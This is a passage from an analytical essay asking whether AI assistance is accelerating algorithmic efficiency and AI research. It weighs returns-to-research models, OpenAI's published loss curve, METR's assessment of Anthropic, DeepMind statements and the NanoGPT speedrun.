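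Even on this assumption, the new formula beats the old one only above roughly 2^560 variables, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The actual algorithm is far less practical. Szeider worked through its settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). It is therefore slower than existing methods on any problem that fits in a computer.

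It also doesn't extend to most other hard problems. A programmer can translate the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, into 3-SAT. But the translation needs so many variables that the new algorithm is no faster than the best existing method, which takes about 2^n steps. Researchers may still find a practical version of the idea, as they have for some other methods that began as pure theory.

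### Are programs getting faster any sooner?

If AI were already speeding up software broadly, programs with a long public record should have started to improve faster. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR study published in August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for such changes. They used AI agents to collect and analyse every public series of discoveries they could find, and took January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might begin to show.

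Security flaws showed a sharp acceleration. Researchers reported 39 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of them. Mathematics had probably sped up too. But seven series on making programs or algorithms more efficient showed no clear acceleration:

- Gurobi, the optimisation solver that had become 16 times as fast between 2009 and 2012, gained only a factor of about 1.4 over four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.
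- Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no change in pace. Its developers credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
- The record for compressing a fixed set of Wikipedia pages hadn't moved since October 2023.
- Two contests in training small AI models quickly did include AI contributions, but these were not unusually large.

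The matrix-multiplication exponent was also among the seven, and people had made every improvement in it up to 2024. Two months after the study, it fell further than it had in the previous 36 years, so a flat record is a poor guide to what AI will do next. That drop didn't make any practical program faster, though, and the flat lines for solvers and chess are better evidence about everyday computing.

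Cunningham and Rush found the lack of acceleration puzzling, given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems. They suggest that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that some tasks may suit language models better than others, or that companies may keep their best discoveries to themselves. The choice of programs probably matters too, because Gurobi and Stockfish are among the most carefully tuned programs in the world, and experts had already made most of the easy gains. Ordinary business software is closer to the unoptimised code at the top of Leiserson's table than to the tuned code at the bottom, and none of the seven series covers it. To find out whether agents are making such software faster, someone would have to time a broad sample of everyday programs on the same machine, year after year.

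## What would keep improvement in learning going for decades?

Moore's law held for half a century partly because the chip industry kept putting more effort into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Steady exponential progress can therefore depend on growing research effort to make up for each researcher achieving less. If machine learning is to replace Moore's law, something has to keep research effort in machine learning growing too.

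### The researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom and his fellow economists added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while transistor density grew at a steady pace, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years. Other ways of counting the spending give increases of between 8 and 26 times. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the company's growth.

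Chip research still had unusually large gains for the increase in effort. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while density doubled more than 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. In the US economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort went with only about a third of a doubling in productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew so fast because better chips have so many uses that demand for them justified the cost.

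These data can't prove that the extra researchers caused the progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the figures for the whole US economy and could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that research effort had no effect. They think a similar criticism applies to the other cases. It is hard to believe that chips would have improved as much with only as many researchers as in 1971, but the size of the extra effort's effect is less certain than the factor of 18 suggests.

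### A model of research

Economists often describe the progress of a technology with this formula:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the algorithmic efficiency of learning, and R is research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any one time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. If β is 1, the same number of researchers achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

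For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort. For chips, r was about 5.

If research effort stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With a fixed number of researchers, the second doubling takes 21 months and the fifth takes nine years.

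### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that their effort rises in proportion to A because better methods let the same computers run more or better artificial researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the research effort grows, and progress slows. In this table λ is 1 and the first doubling again takes a year:

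| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Fifth | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 3 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |

With r at 1.25, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years, which is impossible, so the formula has to stop applying at some point. With r at 0.8, ten doublings take 25 years, compared with 20 years under Moore's law. By then each doubling takes almost five years, and progress is still slowing.

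### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether r is above 1 is hard to establish. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for five kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of research effort | Improvement in efficiency | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
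| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
| Stockfish, the chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 55% a year | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |

The brackets show 90% intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues combined another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. In the competitions that Grace examined, SAT solvers took between 5 and 14 years to double their performance. At that pace, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort would give an r of 0.6 to 1.7, instead of 4.2.

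For each of the first four fields, the researchers had only the average pace of progress over the whole period. One number can't determine all the unknowns in the formula, so they started with a broad range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it. The results therefore depend partly on their starting assumptions.

The number of authors can also rise very fast in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, which makes r look low. Counting authors leaves out the growing amount of computation available for experiments. If that computation accounts for some of the improvement, r is lower for researchers alone.

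The data for Stockfish are much better, with 255 measurements of the program's strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. A careful fit to these data gave 0.8, while simply dividing the growth rates gave 2.4. An error this large is worrying because the simple method is often the only one available.

Several later studies rely on the same work, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both that argument and their own model draw heavily on estimates by the same researchers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 by default but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, which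 is enough to put r on either side of 1.

Without AI's help, returns like these would make it hard to match Moore's law for long. If r is 1.4 and research effort doubles every ten years, as it did for chips, learning efficiency doubles only about every seven years. Learning has improved much faster than that, but research effort has also grown much faster than it did for chips. The staff of leading AI companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year. A field of 5,000 researchers that tripled every year would need everyone on Earth within 13 years.

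### More researchers, same computers

AI could provide far more researchers than any company could hire, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no additional chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

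How much this matters depends on how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A good researcher can save computation by choosing more promising ideas, finding mistakes before a run starts or testing an idea on a smaller model. But at some point only an experiment can show which of two plausible ideas works.

The next table shows how much total research effort increases when the number of researchers grows and the supply of computing power stays fixed. Researchers and computing power both start at 1, and each row uses a different way of combining them:

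| How the two combine | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average: researchers can fully replace experiments | 5.5x | 500x |
| Geometric mean: they can partly replace them, with no upper limit | 3.2x | 32x |
| Harmonic mean: replacing them gets harder and harder | 1.8x | 2x |
| Minimum: they can't replace them at all | 1x | 1x |

With the geometric mean, research effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers. If that number rises in proportion to A, progress speeds up only if r is above 2, which is higher than the central estimate for every field in the earlier table except SAT solvers. With the harmonic mean, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double research effort, and progress would slow after that one-time gain.

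Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. One study tried to find out by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of staff and computing changed, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the study's findings as inconclusive. The paper suggests an experiment in which AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

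Some evidence from 2026 counts against the last row of the table. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and METR thinks this was mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labour can help even when compute doesn't grow faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would eventually limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and this evidence doesn't test that more moderate view.

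### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids having to choose a formula for combining researchers and compute. It looks only at how strongly each step of the process responds to the one before. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates without any help from additional people or computers if

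r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The acceleration can stop if any of these responses weakens as AI improves, for example because experiments become the bottleneck.

The paper estimates r with the simple method of dividing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimates that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort for each extra point.

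The best available evidence suggests the actual figure was lower. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best generally available models gained 16 points, and in a survey the company's technical staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. This is a 9% increase in productivity per point, or about 1.5 times the effort for each doubling of efficiency. The paper considers the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and concludes that the feedback was not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself but was getting stronger.

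This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If it grew 2.1-fold a year, as the MIT study of small language models found, the threshold would be about 23%. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale.

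Feedback can help progress last even if it is too weak to cause acceleration. Let F be the product of the three terms in the condition above. When F is below 1, steady growth follows the rule

growth rate of A = r × (growth rate of outside inputs) / (1 − F)

The outside inputs are the people and computers that companies add. With the paper's figures, F is about 0.56, so the same growth in outside inputs supports 2.3 times as much growth in efficiency as it would without feedback. To match Moore's law, outside inputs would have to grow by about 15% a year, doubling every four and a half years. That may be possible for a decade or two, but over fifty years it would mean a roughly 2,000-fold increase.

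Customers could pay for part of this growth, as they did for chips. The paper describes a second kind of feedback, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that companies spend on computers and data. Revenue at AI companies has been roughly tripling each year, although investors still finance much of their spending. The effect on the wider economy looks much weaker so far. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

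### How much room is left?

Research can't push efficiency past a fixed limit. That limit can be close for some parts of training, as when a routine already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

Such limits can turn an acceleration into what the paper calls a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly steps in training, total efficiency can at most double, and further progress has to come from the other step. In one METR test the paper describes, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human researchers did.

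The limit on efficiency gains for learning as a whole is much harder to estimate. The lowest possible loss limits how good a model can become, but it doesn't determine how little compute a model needs to reach a given level. In image recognition, Thompson and colleagues found a gap between the compute needed in practice and in theory. That gap leaves room for large gains, though nobody has shown that a practical method can reach the theoretical minimum.

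A rough calculation suggests that language models' need to learn facts could stop training efficiency from improving at its current pace for two decades, but seems unlikely to stop it from improving at the pace of Moore's law. Suppose a model takes 10^27 FLOPs to train today. If efficiency kept tripling every year, an equally good model would need only about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs after twenty years. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on about 50 million tokens, the length of a few hundred novels. Such a model might reason well, but it couldn't know nearly as many facts as today's models, because most of them wouldn't be in its training text. At the pace of Moore's law, the model would still have about 10^24 FLOPs after twenty years, enough to train 30 billion parameters on more than five trillion tokens.

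Davidson and Houlden also consider human learning as another yardstick. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a person uses about 10^24 in the first thirty years of life, a thousandth of the training compute in this example. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands. The figure also leaves out what evolution contributed before birth, and there is no reason to think that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

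People also learn language from far fewer words than today's models do, which suggests that better methods could get more out of each example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* argues that most past gains came from such methods. If so, a shortage of data need not stop progress. If Millidge is right that most of the gains came from better data instead, further gains depend on the type of data. The gains from filtering web pages will run out, but developers may be able to keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI could help write them.

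## Has AI-assisted research already made learning improve faster?

AI progress sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic over the past year or so, while AI systems took over a growing share of both companies' research. AI assistance probably caused part of the speed-up at Anthropic, though researchers disagree about how much. The case is weaker for OpenAI, whose models may have improved quickly because the company had just solved a long-standing training problem.

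### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. The losses are for base models, which have finished pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) but haven't gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested all the models on the same held-out sample of its own code.

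According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's best models have gone below 0.8. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so the losses are not in bits and a loss of L corresponds to a perplexity of e^L. On average, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number of tokens is 2.1 at a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics.

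Most of the improvement came recently. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. During that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from the later stages of training, with one clear exception, the larger model GPT-4.5.

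A scaling law predicts the opposite pattern. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the simple law L = E + k·C^(−a) gives

yearly fall in loss = a · ln(G) · (L − E)

The last term is the distance to the floor. It shrinks as the model improves, so loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows steadily. For loss to start falling seven times as fast, effective compute has to grow much faster than before, unless the exponent or the test changed.

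OpenAI hasn't published a or E for this test. With a at 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, both chosen for illustration, a model with a loss of 0.9 would improve at these rates:

| Yearly fall in loss | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 1.7x |
| 0.10 | 12.5x |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 49x |

The middle row is the growth we would expect if training compute rose 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5x. On these assumptions, the slow years need explaining even more than the fast ones. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 in four years is about 5x a year, so the recent burst would not have made up for the earlier delay. This conclusion depends heavily on the exponent a. If a were 0.05, the four-year figure would be about 24x, and OpenAI would be ahead of the expected pace.

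### What could have caused the break?

Better training methods, better data and larger training runs would all lower the loss, and AI could have helped with any of them. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which of these caused the improvement, because it plots loss against time. Training with 50 times as much compute and the old methods could lower the loss as much as making the methods 50 times as efficient. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against their training FLOPs, which would help distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

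Training data could matter especially on this test, because a model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. Better data brought most of the efficiency gains in Patel and Han's experiments with small models.

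Another possibility is that OpenAI was recovering from past failures. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that two years of research came to fruition at once in Spud, a model from around March 2026. Only five or six months seem to separate Spud from the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That would leave OpenAI time to fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary human research and then scale up a few times using computers it already had.

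gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the timing of the break and also accounts for the slow years, which AI assistance in 2026 can't do. But it relies on public remarks and guesses about when OpenAI trained each model. AI agents might also have helped to fix the training problems.

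Pachocki's forecast is a reason to doubt that AI made most of the discoveries behind the fall. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in the post that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already produced such an avalanche in early 2026, he would presumably have said so. AI could still have contributed in smaller ways, such as by writing code and running experiments.

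Part of the break may also come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and OpenAI would have made more progress in the slow years than the chart suggests. The change in tokenization came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. An artefact is possible but unlikely, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

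### Why loss and capability can disagree

On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss falls over time at both companies, but each tests on its own code. Readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not the losses themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post.

Kaplan also warned against relying on loss alone. Besides missing the gains from reinforcement learning, loss can change when a developer alters the training setup or the format of the test. oaoage lists several of Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

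| Model | Loss | Capability (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, scores on the capability index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

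OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index (MCI), both broad measures of capability, shows a matching acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the MCI in their latest evaluations, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The lack of acceleration is surprising if lower loss translates into capability at a steady rate. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. At that rate, nine months of the new trend would add about 40 points, which would be hard to miss.

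METR offered a possible explanation on December 5. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report written by AI and reviewed by an editor, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model taking a benchmark can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, but the loss test scores each prediction without letting the model reason first. Before 2026, models may have improved mainly by learning to use longer reasoning, which raised their benchmark scores without lowering their loss. If those gains then slowed just as pretraining improved, capability could have kept rising at the old pace.

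METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it checks less carefully than its main research. If the hypothesis is right, the break in loss means that pretraining sped up, but overall AI progress may not have.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed study of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 people and reviewing employee surveys, performance data for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute and staffing.

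METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3x to 3x (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks produce estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from other companies, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4x, so Anthropic's progress may have accelerated more than the industry's.

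The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, the 80% estimate implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the speed-up is 1.4x, AI's contribution is smaller, at about a third of the old pace.

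Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Mowshowitz says that with only public models, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise improved at the same rate as before. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong commenter finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. A jump from a new, larger family of models differs from a lasting increase in pace because it doesn't continue by itself.

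Evidence about individual researchers points to a larger effect, but it doesn't measure progress directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. *Notes*, METR's page of shorter research updates, summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. More code helps only if it leads to better models, and testing that requires computing power.

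### Did AI or additional computers speed up research?

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR credits AI with progress that also required more computers. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers generate and code more ideas, a sensible company will buy more computing power to test them.

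Tadepalli uses a version of the research model in which experiments can partly substitute for researchers:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a total speed-up of 2x. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

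Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, includes some support from METR's interviews. One Anthropic researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. METR expects no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, but Tadepalli thinks that is because Anthropic can keep adding compute.

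The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, but Anthropic has to buy more chips or take existing ones away from training and customers. If extra compute gets more expensive, the company will add less of it, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labour and compute are less able to replace each other than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold.

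Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust, but AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, because dividing up compute is a constant concern for Anthropic.

Tadepalli doesn't have a record of how much research compute Anthropic added. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's, which rises about threefold a year. That makes a large increase in research compute plausible. But rapid growth doesn't by itself explain the speed-up, because research compute was presumably also growing before it. To explain it, Anthropic would have to have added research compute faster than before, or moved compute to experiments from other uses.

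METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made experiments easier to run, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that case, AI caused nearly all the speed-up that METR attributes to it. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if research compute were capped, since AI assistance alone would then bring a much smaller gain.

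### Did reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

Another objection is that OpenAI's progress sped up in the same way before AI agents could do much research. Its rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better answers from long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by about the same amount.

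nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, asks why we shouldn't treat Anthropic's break as the same improvement arriving later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the most capable models in the industry might now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two.

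Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first part of this argument. The study compared eight kinds of trend line by how well each predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best overall fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts on it to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reward correct ones.

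METR's estimate partly allows for this, since it gives other factors more of the credit in late 2025 than it does now. Anthropic was already benefiting from training beyond pretraining before its break. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, capability rose by 10 points with almost no change in loss. Those gains may have been small compared with what large-scale reinforcement learning brought later, so they don't settle the question. The best test will be whether Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating, because steadily better AI researchers should keep raising the pace, whereas a late switch to reinforcement learning would raise it only once.

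Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than because research effort grew. People who doubt that AI contributed much must explain why the same researchers achieved more, which suggests that returns to research were higher than they thought. High returns would make AI assistance more powerful once it becomes substantial.

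### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI development. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment.

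A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed in between, or the contribution he described may be too small to show up in the index. An executive's general remark is weaker evidence than a record of measurements, even when it is more recent.

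Both statements could also be true. AI assistance may have kept the pace steady by making up for ideas getting harder to find, as extra researchers probably did in the chip industry, but a capability index alone can't show that.

### A contest with a public record

Companies keep their data secret and many things change at once, so a small public contest is useful for comparison. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They all use the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Every record comes with its code and an explanation, so anyone can see what changed.

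In April 2026, METR reviewed the contest's history and classified the contributions of people and AI agents, as its *Notes* describe. In the first eight months, people cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three with little help from agents. The third record introduced Muon, a better way of adjusting parameters during training, but important ideas kept coming long after those eight months, and a new form of attention appeared only with the 58th record. According to Cunningham and Rush, AI's contributions were not unusually large as of August.

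This is the most direct evidence about who makes learning more efficient, but it has several weaknesses. The list contains only successes, so nobody can tell how many failed attempts people and agents needed for each record. An agent may also have found its idea in published research or in another contestant's code. And a person who submits a record may have used AI for part of the work, which makes human and AI contributions hard to separate.

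The contest is also small in scale, and some methods may work only in large runs. Agents might therefore contribute more inside AI companies than they do in the contest, particularly if much of the work there is running many experiments.

### Faster learning or just faster progress?

To replace better chips, learning has to produce more from each unit of compute. Only the speedrun comes close to measuring this directly, because its hardware stays the same. But a contestant can still win by using the chips better, without reducing the amount of arithmetic. The speedrun shows large efficiency gains, but no clear sign that AI has accelerated them.

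OpenAI's loss record shows that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but larger training runs could have produced the same curve without learning becoming more efficient. Google DeepMind's index has the same limitation, and the company credits compute for the one result above the trend.

METR's findings at Anthropic are the strongest sign of faster learning per unit of training compute. If capabilities improve faster while training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must be making up the difference. We can estimate how much if we assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that training compute was growing 5x a year, and efficiency 2.5x, before the speed-up:

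| Speed-up in capability | Efficiency growth it would require |
|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3.2x a year |
| 1.4x | 6.9x a year |
| 2x | 31x a year |
| 2.9x | about 300x a year |

Efficiency accounts for only part of the growth in capability, so it has to speed up by more than capability does. To match METR's central estimate, efficiency would have to grow 31-fold a year, well above most estimates of its past rate. A 2.9x speed-up would require a rate that is hard to believe, so some of the measured speed-up probably comes from other sources, such as a one-time jump from a larger model or reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the benchmarks. A 1.4x speed-up would require much less, though efficiency would still be improving about twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

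That would be faster learning per unit of training compute, but not necessarily per unit of all the compute Anthropic uses. If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up came partly from running many more experiments, which also need chips. To tell how much came from better research alone, we would need to compare Anthropic's efficiency gains with its spending on experiments before and after the speed-up, but those figures are not public.
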